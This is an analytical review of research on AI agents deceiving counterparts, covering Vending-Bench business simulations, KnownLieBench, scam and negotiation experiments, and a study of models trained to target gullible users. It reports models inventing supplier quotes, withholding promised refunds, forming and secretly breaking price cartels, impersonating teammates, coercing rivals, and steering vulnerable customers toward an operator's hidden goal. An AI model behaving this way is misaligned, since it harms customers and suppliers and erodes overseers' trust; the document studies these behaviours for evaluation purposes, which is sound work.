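Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs, while Sol refunded $655. If Sol's total also covers six runs, it refunded about $109 per run, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model pays to process) and carried no clear penalty.

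Failing to pay refunds treats customers badly, but it is not necessarily deception. A seller who ignores a complaint makes no false statement, and the customer knows that no money has arrived. A seller who promises a refund and then does not send it may mislead the customer into no longer asking. The refund totals do not distinguish ignored complaints from broken promises.

Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Most of these truces were attempts to stop competing on price. Customers in the Arena almost always buy from the cheapest machine, so a machine can profit from joining a truce and earn even more by breaking it. Suppose three machines each sell ten cans a day at an agreed price of $3, and each can costs them $1. Each machine earns $20 a day. If one drops its price to $2.90, it could sell all 30 cans and earn $57, leaving the other two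 with nothing.

An agent that agrees to charge $3 while planning to charge $2.90 is lying, whereas one that agrees sincerely and lowers its price a week later is breaking a promise. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes Opus 5 as pretending to cooperate while secretly lowering its prices, so at least some of its broken agreements look like lies. Vending Times reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

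The number of broken truces is also an awkward measure of good conduct. Competitors who agree on prices usually break the law, and a model that kept all its truces would have been more honest with its rivals but worse for customers. Opus 5 recognised at one point that a price agreement could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, yet it later proposed price floors and dividing products between machines.

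GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lied to another AI about its identity rather than about a price or a plan. It obtained Claude's strategy by posing as a teammate. Agents that know each other only by pseudonym cannot easily check such a claim, whereas a human colleague could phone to confirm it.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Conduct has not improved steadily from one Claude model to the next. The table lists the main findings in order of model release, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison. A dash means the accounts of the test give no specifics.

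| Model | Customers | Suppliers | Rival AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Promised a refund and never sent it | Invented quotes and made a false claim of exclusivity | Formed a price cartel and charged desperate rivals high markups |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | Kept an extra shipment that the supplier had not billed | Made a rival dependent on its supplies, then threatened to cut it off |
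| Claude Opus 4.7 | Paid no refunds | Invented quotes | Formed price cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | Refunded everybody | Quoted real prices | Joined cartels in some runs and refused in others |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | No deception found, but paid large sums to scammers | Fixed prices, less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reasoned that it could skip a refund | Invented a lower quote | Started every cartel in five runs |
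| Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 over six runs | Invented quotes | Broke 11 truces |

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of one model deceiving more than one kind of counterpart. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model agreed to refund a customer and then withheld the money. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to suppliers by inventing quotes and falsely claiming exclusivity. It treated rivals harshly but not always dishonestly. Futurism reports that it sold goods at a markup to competitors who badly needed them, and they could see the price.

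The same caution applies to Mythos Preview. Threatening to cut off a dependent customer is coercion, but it isn't a lie if the threat is real. Keeping the unbilled shipment is closer to deception, because the model knew about the supplier's mistake and profited by staying silent. Andon Labs tested only an early version of the model, and Anthropic expected the final version to behave somewhat better.

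Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deceptive or power-seeking behavior seen in the three earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, and it threatened a rival with a price war unless the rival returned to the agreed price. It was also easy to cheat, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

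There is only weak evidence that a model which stops lying also stops suspecting others of lying. Opus 4.8 did badly in other ways too, often leaving its machine mostly empty and rewriting the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Andon Labs suspects that it reasoned at such length that it kept having to compress its memory, and it performed much better with less reasoning. GPT-5.5 is also a counterexample, because it quoted real prices to suppliers and paid its refunds, yet made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

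Opus 4.8's restraint may have come from concern about consequences rather than a commitment to honesty, since it tended to mention them when it declined to do something unethical. It rejected one collusion scheme as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had turned down collusion, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior, one like Opus 4.8 could start lying again once it decided that nobody would punish it.

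Deception returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". It was also the only model to start price collusion in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test).

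Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids wrongdoing that is easy to detect, rather than wrongdoing that would do the most real-world harm. If so, its refusals depend on the kind of wrongdoing rather than on who the victim is.

Lying did not reliably lead to better results. Fable 5 finished last in its Arena contest, behind two models that Andon Labs found more honest, and Opus 5 lost to Sol. Opus 5 did set the record for highest balance when it played without rivals, but nobody has measured how much of that balance came from invented quotes and unpaid refunds.

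Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behavior, ahead of Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 in the vending business. A model's average score over many situations can improve while its conduct in one of them gets worse, so a good audit result does not guarantee honest dealing with suppliers. These models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, which may behave differently.

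### Why this is not yet a comparison of counterparts

The table shows more lies to suppliers than to customers, but this mostly reflects what each group talks about, not how readily Claude deceives them. Suppliers haggle over prices, which gives a buyer constant reasons to mention a better offer. A customer who asks for $2 because a chocolate bar got stuck offers few openings for an invented quote.

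Andon Labs adjusted for the number of messages once, when it compared two models. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it would have proposed more schemes even at the same rate per email. But the share of its emails that tried to coordinate with rivals was also more than twice Opus 4.8's. Nobody has published a similar calculation for one model's lies to suppliers, customers and rivals.

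Even a deception rate per message would compare different kinds of acts. An invented quote is false when the model writes it, but a broken truce may have begun as a sincere promise, and an unpaid refund may involve no statement at all. The model's motives also differ, since it needs its suppliers for the rest of the year, wants its rivals to fail, and has little to lose by annoying a customer.

Customers and rivals also differ in whose interests are at stake. A deceived customer loses their own money, while the Arena's agents compete for their own survival and seem to have no human owners. In the post-mortem experiment, GPT-5 lied less when a human director was in the background. If Claude shared that tendency, it would lie less to customers than to rivals because of who bears the loss. The vending business offers no way to separate that effect from the effect of who reads the email.

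Andon Labs picked most of the published incidents as examples from six runs per model, each with 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 18,000 to 36,000 messages in total. A quoted lie shows that the model lied at least once, but not how often. Andon Labs could not find deception by Opus 4.8, but how reassuring that is depends on whether its search would have caught a lie as brief as a made-up price in the middle of a long email.

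The model may not believe that any of its counterparts are real. Fable 5 wrote that it "could reasonably skip" a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 justified coordinating prices by reasoning about what "the sim" allowed. This evaluation awareness matters here because a model that regards the customer, the supplier and the rival as equally fictional isn't choosing between human and AI victims. Accounts of the July contest disagree on whether the models knew they were in a simulation. Retail Systems writes that they did, while Vending Times reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, considers this unclear.

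Poker players have all agreed to a game in which bluffing is allowed, but nothing in the vending prompt indicates that the suppliers have agreed to be lied to. Some people still compare the model's lies to bluffing and see nothing wrong with them, especially since a prompt that says to do whatever it takes can sound like permission. But a company that deploys a purchasing agent may well give it an equally blunt instruction about saving money, and many people would probably pay the refunds even if they knew that the customers were imaginary. The simulation cannot show what the model would do if it believed that the suppliers were real.

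Andon Labs could turn the benchmark into a proper comparison by changing only the identity labels. In half of the runs, it could tell the model that people operate the rival machines, and in the other half that AIs do. Pseudonyms such as "Owen" would be plausible in both versions. For customers, it could attribute each refund request to either the buyer or the buyer's AI assistant, keeping the wording and the $2 at stake the same.

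Testing this with full runs would be slow. With six runs per condition, a particular lie would have to appear in at least five more runs under one label than under the other to reach the usual standard of significance. Distinguishing lie rates of 30% and 40% would take 712 runs, or 43 to 71 billion tokens at 60 to 100 million tokens per simulated year.

Reusing saved runs would take less computation. A researcher could stop a run just before the model answers a supplier, change the supplier's label throughout the earlier messages, and have the model write only its next reply. Repeating this at several hundred points, taken from many different runs, would show whether the label changes how often the model invents a quote when the stock, cash and offer are the same.

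## Do the differences show that models track who can be misled?

The evidence so far suggests that the differences probably don't show this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports the most direct test, in which 18 models lied to suspicious customers about as often as to trusting ones, although the trusting ones were much easier to fool. A 2024 experiment showed that a model can learn to single out gullible people if its training rewards it for doing so. But nobody has shown that models' judgments about who is easy to fool explain why GPT-5 lied more to reviewers labeled as AIs, or why Claude invents quotes when it negotiates with suppliers.

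### Three steps

Selective deception means lying more to counterparts who are more likely to believe the lie. To show that a model does this strategically, a researcher has to establish that the model estimates how credulous the counterpart is, that this estimate changes what it says, and that the change raises its payoff.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. A seller might notice that a buyer believes everything and take more care to be honest with that buyer. It might lie more to the buyer but gain nothing, because the buyer would have paid the full price anyway. It might also earn more from credulous buyers without noticing their credulity, because the same lies work better on them. A gap in lie rates between two kinds of counterpart is therefore mainly evidence about the second step, and a gap in prices is mainly evidence about the third.

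### When does a lie pay?

Let p be the chance that the counterpart believes the lie, g the amount the liar gains if so, and c the amount the liar loses if not. On average, the lie pays when

pg − (1 − p)c > 0

Suppose a car seller could get $300 more by inventing a service history, but would have to cut the price by $100 to keep a buyer who caught the lie. If half of all buyers would believe it, the lie is worth $150 − $50 = $100 on average. If one in ten would, it is worth $30 − $90 = −$60. The lie breaks even when p, the chance that the buyer believes it, equals c ÷ (g + c), where g is the gain if the lie is believed and c is the loss if it is caught. Here that is 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. The bicycle seller who invents a rival offer gains $12.50 if the buyer believes it. If a buyer who sees through the lie walks away, the seller loses the $15 that an honest deal would have earned, so the lie pays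 only if p is above about 0.55.

A constant lie rate doesn't prove that a model ignores credulity. Under the formula, the car seller gains on average by lying to a buyer with a 40% chance of believing the lie and to one with a 90% chance, since both are above the 25% break-even point. If a failed lie carries no penalty, the seller gains on average by lying to anyone who might believe it. A fair test therefore needs a real penalty for getting caught and counterparts on both sides of the break-even point.

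The label "human" or "AI" could affect all three quantities. An AI buyer might check a claim against a database in seconds, which would lower p. A person might post an angry review, which would raise c. So even a seller that calculates carefully could treat humans and AIs differently for reasons other than how easily each is misled.

### Other explanations for a gap

Credulity alone cannot easily explain the director result in *Do Models Lie More to Other Models?*, because the AI reviewer was just as easy to fool whoever the director was. Most of the models that played Kim's guessing game expected AIs to reason further than people do. If they also expect AIs to be harder to fool, selective deception would lead them to lie less to AIs rather than more.

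A model might instead give humans more moral weight. This would subtract an amount, m, from the expected value of lying to a person, so the lie is worthwhile only when pg − (1 − p)c − m is positive. If the car seller's model treats deceiving a person as equivalent to losing $100, its break-even point rises from 0.25 to 0.50 for people and stays at 0.25 for AIs. If m is $300 or more, lying to a person is never worthwhile.

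Other explanations don't require the model to weigh the consequences of deception. Honesty training that consists mainly of conversations with people may not generalize to conversations with AIs, or a model may treat an AI counterpart as a sign that it is being tested. The gap could also be an artefact if the judge misreads impersonal messages to AIs or if one kind of counterpart asks more questions.

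Researchers could distinguish selective deception from most of these rival explanations by varying the identity label and credulity independently. The same model would negotiate with credulous and sceptical counterparts, and the prompt would call each kind human in half of the runs and AI in the other half. The table shows which counterparts should hear more lies under each explanation, assuming that the label shifts lying in the same direction as it did with GPT-5.

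| Explanation | Credulous human | Sceptical human | Credulous AI | Sceptical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective deception | More | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| More moral weight for humans | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
| Honesty training mainly with human listeners | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
| AI counterpart taken as a sign of a test | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
| Judge misreads messages to AIs | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
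| Sceptical counterparts ask more questions | Fewer | More | Fewer | More |

Four of the explanations predict the same pattern, so telling them apart requires further changes to the experiment. If the seller learns that the AI buyer is spending a pensioner's savings, the moral-weight explanation predicts fewer lies, because a person would bear the loss. The explanation based on training with human listeners predicts no change, because the buyer is still an AI. If the model's suspicion of a test is the cause, the gap between the human and AI versions should shrink when both look equally realistic. If the gap comes from how the judge scores lies, it should disappear when a program counts only false figures.

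Scoring errors can be large enough to reverse a result. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight models sent a reader messages about a number between 0 and 1, and a program converted each message to a single figure. When a new prompt led models to name a range instead, the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. In one condition, GPT-5.5 gave exactly the ranges that theory prescribes in 80% of its messages, but the program scored those messages as conveying less than a third of the information they contained. Labeling a counterpart as human or AI could change the format of a model's messages in the same way and cause an automatic judge to score them wrongly.

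Simulated humans could distort the comparison too. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with real and simulated users and found that the user and the model reinforced each other's flattery only when the user was a real person.

Several explanations may also be true at once. Suppose credulous counterparts believe a lie 40% of the time and sceptical ones 10% of the time. A car seller that lies to AIs when the chance of being believed is above 25%, and to people when it is above 50%, would then lie only to credulous AIs. Detecting such a combination takes more negotiations than detecting either effect alone. With lie rates around 35%, about 180 negotiations in each of the four conditions are enough to detect a 10-point overall effect of either credulity or the label. Detecting that the effect of credulity is 10 points larger under one label than under the other takes about 710 per condition,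 or more than 2,800 in all.

### Knowing what the other side wants

The first two steps require a model to learn something about its counterpart and then act on it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this with a counterpart's priorities. The models learned the priorities well but did not use them to their own advantage.

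Copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, played buyer and seller and negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each side had a private ranking of what mattered. In some negotiations, the prompt gave the buyer, the seller or both the other side's priorities. There were 100 negotiations under each arrangement.

The researchers used a language model to extract each negotiator's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. Buyers with the list had correctly described more than 70% of the seller's main priorities by the middle of the negotiation. Negotiators without the list also did better than chance, so they had inferred some priorities from the conversation alone.

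When only the seller had the list, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The list should have helped the seller, because a seller who knows that the buyer cares most about a premium interior can offer one in return for a higher price. The seller's loss could be due to chance, since the reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −0.10 to +0.01, but that range leaves almost no room for a benefit.

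Sellers used the knowledge to accommodate the buyer. They moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted and typically got nothing in return on the terms they cared about most. The final price matched the first price named much more closely than it matched how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made both sides write down what they would give and what they would ask for before every offer. Among informed negotiators, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

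The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-R1, another open model from 2025. Stronger models may make better use of such knowledge. The experiment also concerned priorities and offers rather than credulity and lies. Priorities are probably easier to learn, since buyers ask for what they want but rarely reveal that they are gullible. Even so, the results are a reason not to infer strategy from awareness, because a model could write in its reasoning that a buyer seems trusting and then do nothing to exploit it.

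### Trusting customers hear as many lies as suspicious ones

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* directly varied how credulous the counterpart was. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has a model handle customer service for a company that would save money by denying customers something they are owed. In one case, the customer is entitled to a refund to their card, and the model can deny it by inventing a rule that excludes opened packages.

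Before each conversation, the same model answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The researchers scored only the cases where it answered correctly, so they would not mistake ignorance for lying. The prompt gave the model a business reason to deny the claim but did not tell it to lie. GPT-4o-mini played the customer, starting with high, medium or low trust in the agent. All customers could look up the company's policy, but the trusting ones were less likely to do so.

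On average, the 18 models lied in 24 to 25% of cases at every level of trust. The models differed far more from one another, from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, which never lied, to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lied in more than half of its cases. If the cases were roughly independent, having more than 1,000 at each level would probably have been enough to detect a change of five or six percentage points in the average.

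Lies succeeded more often with trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to the least trusting customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to the most trusting. Success usually meant that the customer failed to catch the lie and went without what they were owed. These models lied in about 38% of cases at every level of trust, so roughly 7% of the least trusting customers lost out to a lie, compared with 22% of the most trusting. The most trusting customers were therefore about three times as likely to lose out, even though the models showed no sign of targeting them.

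The choice of judge does not seem to explain this pattern. GPT-5.1, which scored the conversations, agreed well with human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). When four other models rescored part of the data, lies still succeeded more often with trusting customers in all four sets of scores. The exact success rates are less certain because one of those judges differed from GPT-5.1 by an average of 19 points.

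The constant lie rate is good evidence that these models did not deceive selectively in this setting, but it does not show that they couldn't. Nobody told the agent how trusting the customer was. It had to infer this from the customer's replies, and it may have made false claims early in the conversation, before the customer had reacted to anything. The consequences of getting caught may also have been too small to deter the agent. The customer remembered earlier lies, but if the agent eventually granted a refund it owed anyway, it lost little by lying first.

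A revised version could address both problems by telling the agent how many of its past claims the customer had checked and fining it for each lie the customer caught. If the agent still lied equally often to everybody, the failure would be in the second step, since the agent would have the information and a reason to use it.

Coffey and colleagues found hints of the opposite result in their used-car experiment. But their weaker buyers differed from the stronger ones in more than gullibility, whereas KnownLieBench changed only the customer's trust.

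### Why sceptics may hear more lies

In some settings, a sceptical counterpart gives a dishonest model more reason to lie. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models run a common online scam. The seller offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, but the furniture never arrives. Squire instructed the model to get the money but did not use the word "scam" in the prompt. The same model also played the buyer, following one of four descriptions, with 30 conversations for each.

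The credulous buyer needed only an account to pay into. The "progressive" buyer also wanted prompt delivery and terms that did not change. The cautious buyer wanted protection, such as paying half on delivery, and the guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found. When the model went along with the scam, 89% of credulous buyers and 92% of cautious ones paid in advance, but only 21% of guarded ones did.

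The guarded buyer's demand led Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 to tell further lies, inventing names or phone numbers that were not in their instructions. Kimi gave a guarded buyer a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. DeepSeek called its invented number "fabricated but consistent" in its reasoning.

The formula explains why a seller that cares only about money might lie less to a credulous buyer. If the buyer will pay anyway, inventing a phone number gains the seller nothing, so g is zero. With a guarded buyer, the same lie could be worth the whole $70. Researchers therefore need to record both who heard a lie and who lost money, as Squire did.

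Claude Opus 5.5 took advance payment from 5 of the 30 credulous buyers and 14 of the 30 cautious ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40 (Fisher's exact test). More often, it agreed to let the credulous buyer pay on delivery. Opus may have recognised that this buyer needed protection, which would be the first step of selective deception without the second. But the cautious buyer also gave it an excuse to ask for advance payment, because taking only half the money up front could seem considerate. In one conversation with a cautious buyer, Opus reasoned that this split was "actually buyer-protective".

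Meta's Muse Spark reacted to caution in the opposite way. It warned the cautious buyer about the scam in 16 of 30 conversations, and it took money from 47% of cautious buyers but 83% of progressive ones. So the models that protect some buyers don't all protect the same kind of buyer.

### Do the lies pay?

For the third step, a model has to gain from fitting its lies to the listener. The message experiment of Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggests that models often don't try to fit them. An adviser saw a number between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a product, and wanted the reader to believe that it was slightly higher. The reader wanted the truth. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 theory, the standard one for such situations, a reader who knows about the adviser's bias will discount any exact figure, so the adviser can credibly communicate only a rough range. An adviser who wants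 the estimate to be 0.12 too high can credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.26.

Models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so if the truth was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, they wrote 0.62. This is the best lie to tell a reader who believes every word, because that reader ends up with exactly the estimate the adviser wants. It gains nothing if the reader knows the pattern and subtracts 0.12. The models lied this way without any evidence that their reader was fully credulous.

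Lack of ability was only part of the reason. When the prompt stated how many ranges to use, the reasoning models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, gave a theoretically correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages, but the older models almost never did. Without that hint, telling models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

One model can also profit at another's expense without judging whether the other is gullible. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. Each group used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, or a mix of these models.

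In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as not binding, which produced lasting differences in payoff. An agent that trusts announcements will lose to one that doesn't follow its own, even if neither has considered whether the other is easy to fool. The differences were present in the first round, before any agent had seen another keep or break its word, so they can't have come from learning who was easy to fool.

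Planning to deceive did not guarantee a profit either. In a game where diners split the bill and each can order a cheap or an expensive meal, GPT-5.2 agents playing with copies of themselves broke 96.7% of their announcements, and had nearly always planned to. They earned 2.00 points each, the same as if everyone had openly ordered the expensive meal. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 points each.

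### Models trained to target gullible users

The clearest case of a model singling out susceptible people comes from an experiment that created the behavior through training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, it acted as a therapy chatbot for users tempted by harmful behavior such as drug abuse or theft. Most users rated it well for sound advice, but some rated it well for encouraging the harmful behavior.

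The chatbot received a short background for each user. Susceptible users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, while other users' backgrounds implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to encourage those users' harmful behavior while giving the rest appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two users whose backgrounds were nearly identical except for these traits.

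Here a cue about the user changed the model's behavior and raised its reward, which resembles all three steps. But the model did not need a concept of gullibility to do this. The effect persisted when the backgrounds did not call the susceptible users gullible, so the model could use any details that predicted a good rating. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to manipulate them.

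The targeting was hard to detect and remove. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training mix. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in a travel-booking one, where the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead of lying that a failed booking had succeeded.

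All of the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training on user ratings can produce, not what companies' models have learned. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) partly reproduces the result, reporting similar targeting in a separate training set-up, and contrasts it with training that hides what each user wants. In theory, a model that can't tell users apart will learn whatever suits them on average, so it can't target anyone.

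The most relevant follow-up, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests models as companies release them. It gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise recommend. In one example, an airline's assistant had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. When the customer wrote that money was extremely tight, the assistant used that as a reason to take the voucher.

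The researchers paired each message from a vulnerable customer with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then measured the targeting effect, which is how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation of the vulnerable customers than of the others. Suppose the goal raises the share of replies that exploit the customer's situation from 2% to 20% when money is tight, and from 1% to 9% when it isn't. The targeting effect is 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points.

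Across the nine open models, the measured effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. The models exploited customers with nobody to consult about as much as those with friends and family. For customers who wrote that they didn't understand how such things work, the effect was −3.4 points, so the models exploited them less than customers who claimed to know the subject well.

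Lack of knowledge is the vulnerability closest to credulity, so this result is evidence against selective deception. But Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative only if it used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure. It is natural to use tight finances in a sales argument, but not to say "you don't understand this, so take the voucher." An assistant could also tell an uninformed customer a plain falsehood without mentioning their ignorance, and that reply would not be counted.

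GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in the study, followed the hidden goal of steering customers towards the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, even when the prompt promised it points for success. The Gemini models did so in 86 to 91% of replies under a plain instruction.
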